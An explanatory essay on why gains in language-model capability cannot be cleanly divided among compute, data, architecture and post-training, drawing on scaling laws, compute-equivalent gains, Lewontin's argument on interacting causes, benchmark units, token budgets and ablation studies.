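# Why AI capability gains cannot be divided cleanly among compute, data, architecture and post-training

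## What it means to divide a capability gain among its causes

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Everything they do to it afterwards is post-training. This includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever scored well. When a new model beats an older one on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), people ask how much of the gain came from each of four causes, namely compute, data, architecture and post-training.

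Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Data means the amount, quality and mixture of the text. Architecture and training recipe cover the design of the network and how its developers run pretraining, including how they divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. The fourth cause is post-training. The boundaries between these causes are not sharp. Reinforcement learning (RL) in post-training uses compute and needs its own supply of tasks, and the research group Epoch AI combines better data and better algorithms in one category, "software".

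Published answers differ. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithmic progress has dominated in the past few years, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the methods used on top of pretraining mostly harness intelligence that pretraining produced.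 Some of this disagreement arises only because the claims cover different periods and companies, but the rest would remain even if everyone had the same complete data.

### Why people want shares

One reason to divide a capability gain among its causes is to forecast progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that the length of task an AI agent can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, as has compute. They consider how much progress would slow if compute growth slowed before 2030. A fixed share for compute would make this easy to calculate, but their model has no such share because in it, spending on compute also leads to better algorithms.

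Regulation based on a compute threshold identifies the most capable models only to the extent that their capability comes from compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP of training compute to define the frontier models whose developers have safety duties. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less.

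Pachocki has proposed a different limit, on pretraining loss, which is a base model's average error in predicting the next token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Whether a limit on loss would slow AI down depends on how the causes of capability gains interact. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is unclear how much future progress in post-training depends on better base models. They find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the limit would not restrict post-training, the more important source of gains.

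### The scaling law and the compute-equivalent gain

Most attempts to separate the causes begin with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss. Ho and colleagues use one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and lower is better. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra error from the finite amount of data. A and B set how large these errors are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from many training runs.

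A second formula, C ≈ 6ND, relates compute (C) to parameters (N) and tokens (D), because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

More compute means a larger N, a larger D or both. Better data or a better architecture changes the constants. The formula has no term for post-training, and Kaplan (2026) likewise notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss in general does not depend on the RL stage.

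To compare an improvement in method with an increase in compute, researchers convert the first into the second. Ho and colleagues count an algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. The general form of this is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement without adopting it:

CEG = C_ref / C_new

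C_new is the compute the new method uses to reach a given level of performance, and C_ref is the compute the older, reference method would need to reach the same level. If a new recipe needs 10^24 FLOP to match the performance the old one would reach with 3 × 10^24, its CEG is 3. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the CEG, here 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI used data on frontier models to split capability gains between compute and software, and found that reaching a given capability takes about six times less compute each year, a CEG of 6 per year. The uncertainty is large. The estimates of pretraining progress that Epoch AI collected from the literature range from roughly 1.1 to 300 times per year, including error bars. Even a precise figure would fully describe the improvement only if it were the same at every level of compute.

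### What clean shares would require

For shares to be unambiguous, the causes have to be additive: each must add the same amount whatever else is present. Take two causes, scale (S) and post-training (P), and write v for the score. The old model scores v(0), a model with only the new scale v(S), one with only the new post-training v(P), and the new model, which has both, v(SP). The marginal contribution of a cause is the change in score when it joins a stated set of causes already present. Post-training has two of them:

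added first: v(P) − v(0)

added last: v(SP) − v(S)

Under additivity these are equal. The difference between them is the interaction, the part of the joint gain that is not the sum of the separate gains:

I = v(SP) − v(S) − v(P) + v(0)

S and P play the same role in this expression, so the interaction belongs to the pair and to neither cause alone.

In the scaling law, the effects of model size and data quantity on loss are additive. With the constants fixed, a given increase in N lowers the loss by the same amount whatever D is. The effects of architecture and model size may not be additive. Suppose a better architecture halves A, and A/N^α is 0.4 in a small model. Switching to the better architecture removes 0.2 from the loss. Keeping the old architecture and enlarging the model until the term falls to 0.2 also removes 0.2. Doing both brings the term down to 0.1, which removes 0.3 in total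 rather than 0.4.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model's score on a benchmark depends on a single number, its ability, through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model with ability 0 gets half the questions right. The old model has ability −2. More scale adds 2 and better post-training adds 1, so the new model has ability 1. The four possible scores, in percent, are these:

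| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Old post-training | 11.9 | 50.0 |
| New post-training | 26.9 | 73.1 |

The total gain is 73.1 − 11.9 = 61.2 points. If post-training is credited first, its share is 26.9 − 11.9 = 15.0 points, about 24% of the total, and scale's share is the remaining 46.2 points. If post-training is credited last, its share is 73.1 − 50.0 = 23.1 points, about 38%, and scale's share is 38.1 points. The shares shift by 8.1 points because the interaction between the two causes is credited to whichever comes second.

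All four scores in this example are known exactly, and the effects of the two causes on ability simply add. The interaction comes entirely from the curve that relates ability to score, so a harder or easier benchmark would give a different interaction. The shares still depend on the order in which the causes are credited. Scale alone adds 38.1 points, post-training alone adds 15.0, and combining them adds a further 8.1. Any rule for dividing the gain must give some fraction λ of those 8.1 points to post-training and the rest to scale. Crediting post-training first sets λ to 0, crediting it last sets λ to 1, and averaging over the two orders sets it to one half. The four scores determine everything except λ, and more measurement of the same models would not help to choose it.

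### Lewontin's argument

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued against attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. His argument applies to causes in general. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he wrote, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But when one man only makes mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is an absurd way to decide who contributed more. He thought it even more absurd to ask what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertilizer and what proportion from water. He concluded that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to assign quantities to them for an individual event, and that this can be done only when the causes are utterly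 independent.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, because a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more compute for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so it requires both researchers to come up with ideas and compute to test them. AI's share therefore depends partly on whether it includes the effect of compute that the company bought because of AI.

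Lewontin's argument does not apply to counterfactual questions, such as what the new model in the example would score without one of its improvements. It would score 50.0 without its new post-training, a loss of 23.1 points, and 26.9 without its new scale, a loss of 46.2. Both answers are correct, and a developer deciding what to cut could use either. The losses add up to 69.3 points, more than the total gain of 61.2, but this is not a contradiction because they are not shares of the gain. A counterfactual question must also specify what replaces the component that is removed. Here the replacement is the old model's version, since a model with no compute or no data at all would not exist.

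Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction rather than shares. A norm of reaction is a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The table of four scores above is a small norm of reaction. For real models, the way to get one is a factorial grid, an experiment that trains a model for every combination of the old and new versions of each cause.

A well-known way around the problem is to ask about variation across many plants instead of asking about one. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), a paper in the philosophy of biology, accepts that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population, even though crediting either factor in a single case makes no sense. But it argues that analysis of variance, the standard statistical tool for the job, is badly suited to it. Lewontin's own objection was that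 the result depends on which combinations are in the population. If all the plants get nearly the same amount of water, water will explain almost none of the variation in height, however badly the plants need it.

OpenAI's models show how easily this happens. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and the later o3 is at 0.902. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the three score 127, 142.5 and 149, according to figures in 机器之心. Post-training explains practically all of the difference in their scores, because practically nothing else varies. GPT-4.5 is larger than GPT-4o and also lacks the reasoning training of o1 and o3. It has a lower loss, 0.876, and a higher score, 137, so pretraining looks like the main cause when these two models are compared. Mowshowitz's claim about post-training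 fairly describes what changed at OpenAI in those years. It doesn't conflict with Pachocki's view that post-training mostly harnesses what pretraining produced, because a gain that came from a change in post-training can still depend on pretraining.

Lewontin allowed one exception, when effects really are additive. The differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment, so it no longer matters which combinations are in the sample. He was scornful of the usual reasons for assuming additivity. One is that it is a good first approximation, but he replied that a first approximation holds only near the point where it was made. The worked example supports this. If both improvements are twenty times smaller, so that scale adds 0.1 to ability and post-training adds 0.05, post-training's share is 32% if credited first and 35% if credited last, compared with 24% or 38% for the full-sized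 improvements. The order of credit may therefore hardly matter for a small tweak to a single model, but people mostly ask for shares when the jump was large.

The step from GPT-4o to a model with both a better base and reasoning training is a jump of that kind. GPT-4.5's base came with a gain of 10 points on the index, and o3's post-training came with a gain of about 22. None of these four models combines the two, so we can't tell from their scores whether the joint gain would be about 32 points, more, or less.

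## How the benchmark and the unit of measurement change the shares

In the worked example, scale adds 2 to a model's ability and post-training adds 1. The two interact only through the curve that turns ability into a score. A different test or unit therefore changes the shares, even though the models stay the same.

### A harder and an easier test

A test's difficulty is the ability a model needs to get half the questions right, and a model's score is σ(ability − difficulty). Suppose the original test has a difficulty of 0, a harder one 3, and an easier one −3.

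| | Hard test | Original test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.7% | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| New scale only | 4.7% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| New post-training only | 1.8% | 26.9% | 88.1% |
| Both | 11.9% | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Interaction, in points | +6 | +8 | −12 |
| Post-training's share if it comes first | 10% | 24% | 60% |
| Post-training's share if it comes last | 64% | 38% | 12% |

On the hard test, the old model is near the bottom of the S-shaped curve, where it is almost flat. The slope of this logistic curve at a score of p is p(1 − p), which is 25 points per unit of ability at a score of 50% but less than 1 point per unit at 0.7%. Post-training therefore adds only 1.1 points to the old model's score. The new scale moves the model to a steeper part of the curve, where the same post-training adds 7.2 points. This difference looks like synergy, as if post-training worked properly only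 on large models.

On the easy test, scale and post-training look redundant instead. Post-training adds 15.0 points at the old scale but only 2.9 at the new one, because a model that already scores 95.3% has few points left to gain. At the far ends of the curve, differences between models disappear. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%.

### Points, errors, log loss and log-odds

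Researchers also report results in units other than points. The error rate is 100 minus the score, so it gives the same shares as the score when measured in percentage points. Relative error reduction can give different shares because it is the percentage of the remaining errors that an improvement removes, so going from 20% errors to 10% counts the same as going from 2% to 1%. Log loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gives to the right answer. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the logistic function to recover ability minus difficulty.

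The table shows post-training's share of the gain for the same four models, when it is counted first and when it is counted last. Relative error reductions multiply, so the table uses the logarithm of the error rate, which lets them be added. For log loss, it treats each score as the probability assigned to the right answer.

| Unit | Hard test | Original test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 10%, 64% | 24%, 38% | 60%, 12% |
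| Log of the error rate | 10%, 65% | 16%, 52% | 30%, 36% |
| Log loss | 34%, 32% | 45%, 21% | 63%, 10% |
| Log-odds | 33%, 33% | 33%, 33% | 33%, 33% |

On the original test, post-training adds more points to the larger model's score than to the smaller model's, but it reduces the larger model's log loss by less. The same four results therefore show synergy when measured in points and redundancy when measured in log loss.

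The choice of unit can also change which models appear to benefit most from an improvement. On the easy test, post-training gives the small model five times as many points as the large one. But it removes 56% of the small model's errors (from 26.9% to 11.9%) and 62% of the large model's (from 4.7% to 1.8%). *FLEx* (2026), a paper on a prompting method, reports a real example. The method's gains in larger models look small in points, since many of those models already get 80–95% of the answers right, but larger models often benefit the most when gains are measured by relative error reduction.

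The interaction disappears on all three tests when scores are converted to log-odds, but only because the example assumes a logistic curve. For a real benchmark, nobody knows which curve relates ability to the score.

### Which interactions a change of unit can remove

Psychologists have long had this problem because they measure things like memory by the percentage of answers people get right. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an imaginary experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and their recall falls further in one condition than in the other. Whether they also forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of the stored information relates to the probability of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. With two of them, people do forget faster in that condition. With the third,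 they forget equally fast in both, and with the fourth, they forget faster in the other one.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

An interaction between two causes with two versions each is removable if some change of unit makes their effects add. The change may stretch or squeeze the scale but must keep all results in the same order. Loftus's rule is that such an interaction is removable unless it is a crossover, meaning that the order of the outcomes for one cause depends on the other cause. If post-training helps both small and large models, even unequally, a change of unit can make its effects equal. If it helps large models and harms small ones, no change of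 unit can, because the effects will still have opposite signs. In a year of articles in the journal *Psychology and Aging*, Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions, only four of which were nonremovable.

Many units make the effects add, but they give different shares, so choosing a unit for this property doesn't settle the shares. In the worked example, the order from worst to best is the old model, new post-training only, new scale only, and both. Relabeling these scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the effects add and gives post-training a third of the gain. Relabeling them 0, 1, 9 and 10 also makes the effects add, but gives post-training a tenth. Post-training could get any share between 0 and 50% without changing the order of the four scores. That order establishes only that scale contributed more than post-training.

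Partial knowledge of the curve relating ability to score can be enough to show that an interaction is real. Loftus showed that if the curve rises ever more slowly, as the upper half of an S-curve does, a gap that widens towards higher scores must be a real interaction. If post-training adds more points to a large model than to a small one when all the scores are already high, it must also add more ability, since the flattening curve would have had the opposite effect. By the same reasoning, redundancy near the bottom of the curve, where it steepens, is real. However, the curve alone can produce the synergy on the hard test and the redundancy on the easy test.

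### Crossovers and larger grids

In an early study of instruction tuning, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters and tested them on kinds of tasks that were not in the tuning data. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models and made the three smaller ones worse. This reversal would appear in relative error reduction, log-odds or any other unit. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity.

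In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) later found a different pattern. When they tuned Meta's LLaMA models, which have between 6.7 and 65 billion parameters, the smallest models had the largest relative gains. Their base models, tuning data and tests all differed from those of Wei and colleagues. A crossover is therefore solid evidence that two causes interact in a particular experiment, but it may not hold for small models in general.

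Crossovers can also be hard to tell from floor effects. Suppose small models score almost zero on a benchmark with or without post-training, while large models clearly improve with it. Taken literally, these scores mean that post-training has no effect on small models, and no change of unit can turn zero effect into a gain. But Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline, because tests that are much too hard or too easy can't detect small differences.

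With three versions of each cause, an experiment can reveal more. Loftus gives a set of made-up numbers that can stand for the scores of three model sizes with three post-training methods, P, Q and R:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| P | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Here, larger models always do better with a given method, and at every size R beats Q, which beats P. But no unit makes the effects of method and size add. Suppose one did, so that every score was the sum of a value for the method and a value for the size. A medium model with R beats a large one with Q, so R + medium > Q + large. A small model with Q beats a medium one with P, so Q + small > P + medium. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives R + small > P + large. That would mean the small model with R beats the large one with P, but the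 small model scores 0.50 and the large one 0.55.

This test is called double cancellation. If the large model with P scored 0.40 instead, the scores would pass the test, and some unit would remove the interaction. A factorial grid with three or more versions of each cause can therefore reveal interactions that a grid of four models cannot.

### Different benchmarks measure different abilities

The tests so far have measured one ability at different levels of difficulty, but real benchmarks also measure different abilities. When Wang and colleagues tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions, its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU rose from 42.3 to 49.7, while its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 14.5 to 4.0. Tuning the same model on worked solutions instead raised the mathematics score to 40.0 but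 lowered its score on a programming test from 28.6 to 23.7. Whether post-training made a positive or negative contribution therefore depended on the benchmark. No choice of curve could reconcile these results, because a single ability can't rise and fall at the same time.

The effects of pretraining also vary by benchmark. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, they varied the split between model size and amount of data to find the best split for each skill. At a given budget, the best model for questions that depend on factual knowledge was larger and trained on less text than the best model for programming tasks.

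The training text contained about three times as many fact-rich documents as documents with code, which might have explained why knowledge needed more parameters than code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the proportions at their smallest compute budget. The best model size for each skill changed, but knowledge still needed more parameters when the proportions of relevant text were equal. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

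If a developer makes a model larger and also trains it on more data, size will tend to account for more of the gain on a knowledge benchmark, and data for more of the gain on a programming benchmark. The compute-equivalent gain from an improvement can also differ between benchmarks. Measuring loss instead still requires a choice, because loss is an average over a particular body of text. At the smallest compute budget, switching between validation sets (the texts on which researchers measure loss) changed the best model size by more than 30%. At the three largest budgets, the difference was still over 10%.

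### The token budget is part of the metric

A current model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use while working on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. They compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with larger ones:

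| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
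| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages have wide margins, of about 11 and 10 points. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their starting budgets are already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench's typical budget, by contrast, is small, and all six models stopped improving within it.

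Scoring rules also affect benchmark scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. This raised scores by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam) compared with counting only the first answer.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the token budget affects comparisons between them. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% chance of success. For the best current models, this rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend in this measure is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. That extra progress comes from the interaction between better models and more test-time compute. Evaluators will miss it if they test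 only at the smaller budget, and will attribute all of it to the models if they test only at the larger one.

No token budget is obviously neutral. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), AI agents on four benchmarks kept improving as the budget rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although the returns eventually declined. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single score. Shares could likewise be calculated separately at each budget.

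### Whether progress has accelerated

The choice of metric can also affect whether progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits trends to four measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three: METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), the Epoch Capabilities Index, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted later results. Reasoning models start with a jump and then improve about two to three times as fast as the others.

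The fourth measure is an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. A single straight line fits the index best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could be hard to detect.

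Reasoning training's estimated share of recent progress would probably be large on the first three measures and much smaller on the fourth. The first three focus more on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Even on those measures, the jump is hard to attribute to one cause, because developers increased reinforcement learning and test-time compute during the same few months.

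Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the unit. If the time horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate, its graph curves upward when plotted in hours but is a straight line when plotted in logarithms. Epoch AI used logarithms, so its finding of acceleration for this measure means that growth was faster than exponential.

### Putting all benchmarks on one scale

One response to these problems is to combine many benchmarks into a single measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published such a method in December 2025, and Epoch AI uses it for its Capabilities Index. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

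score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The three tests in the worked example follow this formula, with a slope of 1 and difficulties of 3, 0 and −3. The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability from questions of varying difficulty. *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs* (Embretson, 1996) applied that theory to the problem Loftus described.

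Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so that the benchmarks overlap. A model near the ceiling of one test may score in the middle of the range on another, so the method can compare models that no single benchmark could separate. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, but neither affects the shares, because shares are ratios of differences. If the formula is right, the method would recover the gains of 2 and 1 in the worked example and give post-training a third of the total, whatever the mix of hard and easy tests.

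Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, however, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, so the data do not establish that the curve is logistic. On the straight line, equal gains in ability add equal points until the score reaches 0% or 100%, whereas on the logistic curve they add fewer and fewer points as the score approaches either limit. The two can therefore give different shares for a model that scores close to 0% or 100% on most of its tests.

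The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not really true. Their formula underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and overestimates Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. They see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. If a developer improves its data or post-training mainly for programming, only part of the benefit will show up on the common scale, and how much depends on how many of the 38 benchmarks involve programming. Individual tasks vary even more. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

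The common scale also doesn't remove the effect of token budgets. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested models under different conditions, and when a model had several scores on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest. C_m therefore reflects both the model and whatever test-time compute it had.

To separate training compute from everything else, they use a second formula:

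C_m = k ln F_m + b

F_m is the model's training compute, k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln F_m, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of LLaMA models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. With that value, b rises by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To get the same increase from compute alone, ln F_m would have to rise by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. That means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about six, which is the source of the estimated sixfold yearly efficiency gain.

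The capability of the best models grew by about 0.55 units a year, which implies that the yearly rise in b of 0.297 accounts for about 54% of the growth and compute for the rest. These shares change with the models used for the estimate. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly rise in b of 0.26, or 47% of the growth, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a yearly rise in b of 0.40, or 73%. The corresponding efficiency gains are 4-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range, including statistical uncertainty, is 1-fold to 50-fold. Since b combines data, architecture and post-training, the method can't divide the software share among them.

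The formula represents progress as an upward shift of the line that relates capability to the logarithm of compute, with its slope k unchanged. A year's improvements are then worth the same multiple of compute to a small training run as to a huge one, but if k increases, they are worth more to the larger run. Raising k by 0.02 adds about 0.18 units more at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, which is over half a year of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate. Ho and colleagues note that the slope may well change in this way, but they had too little data on frontier models at widely different levels of compute to test it.

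## Why improvements measured one at a time do not multiply

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is a multiplier, so people usually combine two gains by multiplying them. If one improvement halves the compute needed to reach a given loss and another cuts it to a third, the two together should cut it to a sixth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the conventional theory of algorithmic gains. It is equivalent to assuming that the logarithms of the gains add, since ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 6.

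Companies describe their own work in the same way. The startup Magic writes in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe is over ten times as compute-efficient as those of leading open-weight models, and calls its progress the "multiplicative result of tens of changes". If 30 equal changes produced a tenfold gain, each would need to raise efficiency by only about 8%. At 5% each, the total gain would be 4.3-fold, so small errors in measuring each change produce a large error in the total. Magic avoided this problem by comparing its finished models directly with other companies' models, but anyone who wants to know what each change contributed still faces it.

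### Reverting one component at a time

Researchers estimate the separate factors with an ablation study. They replace one component of a complete modern model with its older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss.

Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, that had only 3.6 million parameters. Their target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach. They tried at least three learning rates for each version. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.)

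| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding (how the model tracks word order) | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44× |
| Position of normalization (rescaling of a layer's numbers) | after the layer | before the layer | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | layernorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
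| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

They then built a "Retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting everything in the table except the optimizer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. These improvements are sub-multiplicative, meaning that their joint CEG is smaller than the product of their separate CEGs.

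A second comparison started from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent architecture that reads text one token at a time. The predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. The prediction multiplies 3.55× for the components in the Retro comparison by about 6.1× for the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer. Dividing the measured 7.9× by the 1.33× measured in the Retro comparison gives about 5.9× for that step, close to the predicted 6.1×. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from components that the first comparison had already tested, so the second comparison adds little new evidence.

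The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from scaling laws fitted to models of several sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves, they got 2.7× for the Retro transformer and 5.9× for the LSTM. They did not fit scaling laws for most single components, so 2.7 is probably the fairer number to compare with 3.55. The research organisation Forethought, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), takes the gap between 3.5 and 1.3 as evidence that such improvements do not multiply. There is a shortfall with either figure, but it is much smaller with 2.7.

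### Old parts in a new model

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. This swap would therefore exaggerate the value of modern engines, and the same test would exaggerate the value of any other modern part. In AI, they point out that the optimizer Adam makes transformers more efficient, yet most of the best LSTMs used RMSProp or plain SGD.

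If this explanation is right, the result depends on whether researchers remove improvements from the new model or add them to the old one. Suppose a modern model needs 1 unit of compute to reach some loss. With an old component A it needs 2 units, and with an old component B it needs 3. With both old components it still needs only 3, because they work well together. Removing each improvement separately from the modern model gives gains of 2× and 3×. Their product, 6×, is twice the true joint gain of 3×, so the improvements look sub-multiplicative. Adding each improvement separately to the old model gives no gain for the new A (3 units before and after) and 1.5× for the new B (from 3 units to 2). Their product, 1.5×, is half the true joint gain, so the improvements look super-multiplicative.

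For two components, the two products always satisfy

(product of gains by removal) × (product of gains by addition) = (joint gain)²

which in this example is 6 × 1.5 = 3². The relation also holds for more components if, in logarithms, they interact only in pairs. Under that assumption, it gives a rough check on the Retro transformer. With a joint gain of 1.33, adding the improvements one at a time to the old model would give a product of 1.33²/3.55, or about 0.5. On balance they would have doubled the compute needed, which is hard to believe of changes that researchers adopted because they seemed to help. With a joint gain of 2.7, the product would be about 2, which is much more plausible.

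### Uneven tuning

Some of the gap between 3.55 and 1.33 could come from differences in procedure, in addition to the mismatch between old and new parts. A model with a badly chosen learning rate needs extra compute, which gets wrongly counted in an ablation study as part of the component's value. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the complete Modern, Retro and LSTM systems more thoroughly than the single reversions, testing eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes. They also trained the models for the scaling laws on twice as many tokens per parameter.

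An optimizer's measured advantage can depend heavily on tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD when the batch size (the number of examples processed in each update) was above 128. With a batch size of 64 and settings that other researchers recommend, AdamW's advantage over SGD was a moderate 1.67×. They acknowledge that undiscovered, better settings could shrink the gaps they measured.

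An optimizer's measured speedup depends partly on how well researchers tuned it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that many claimed speedups over AdamW came from insufficient tuning. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4× up to 1.4 billion parameters for three of the newer optimizers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, if researchers adjust the settings correctly as models grow.

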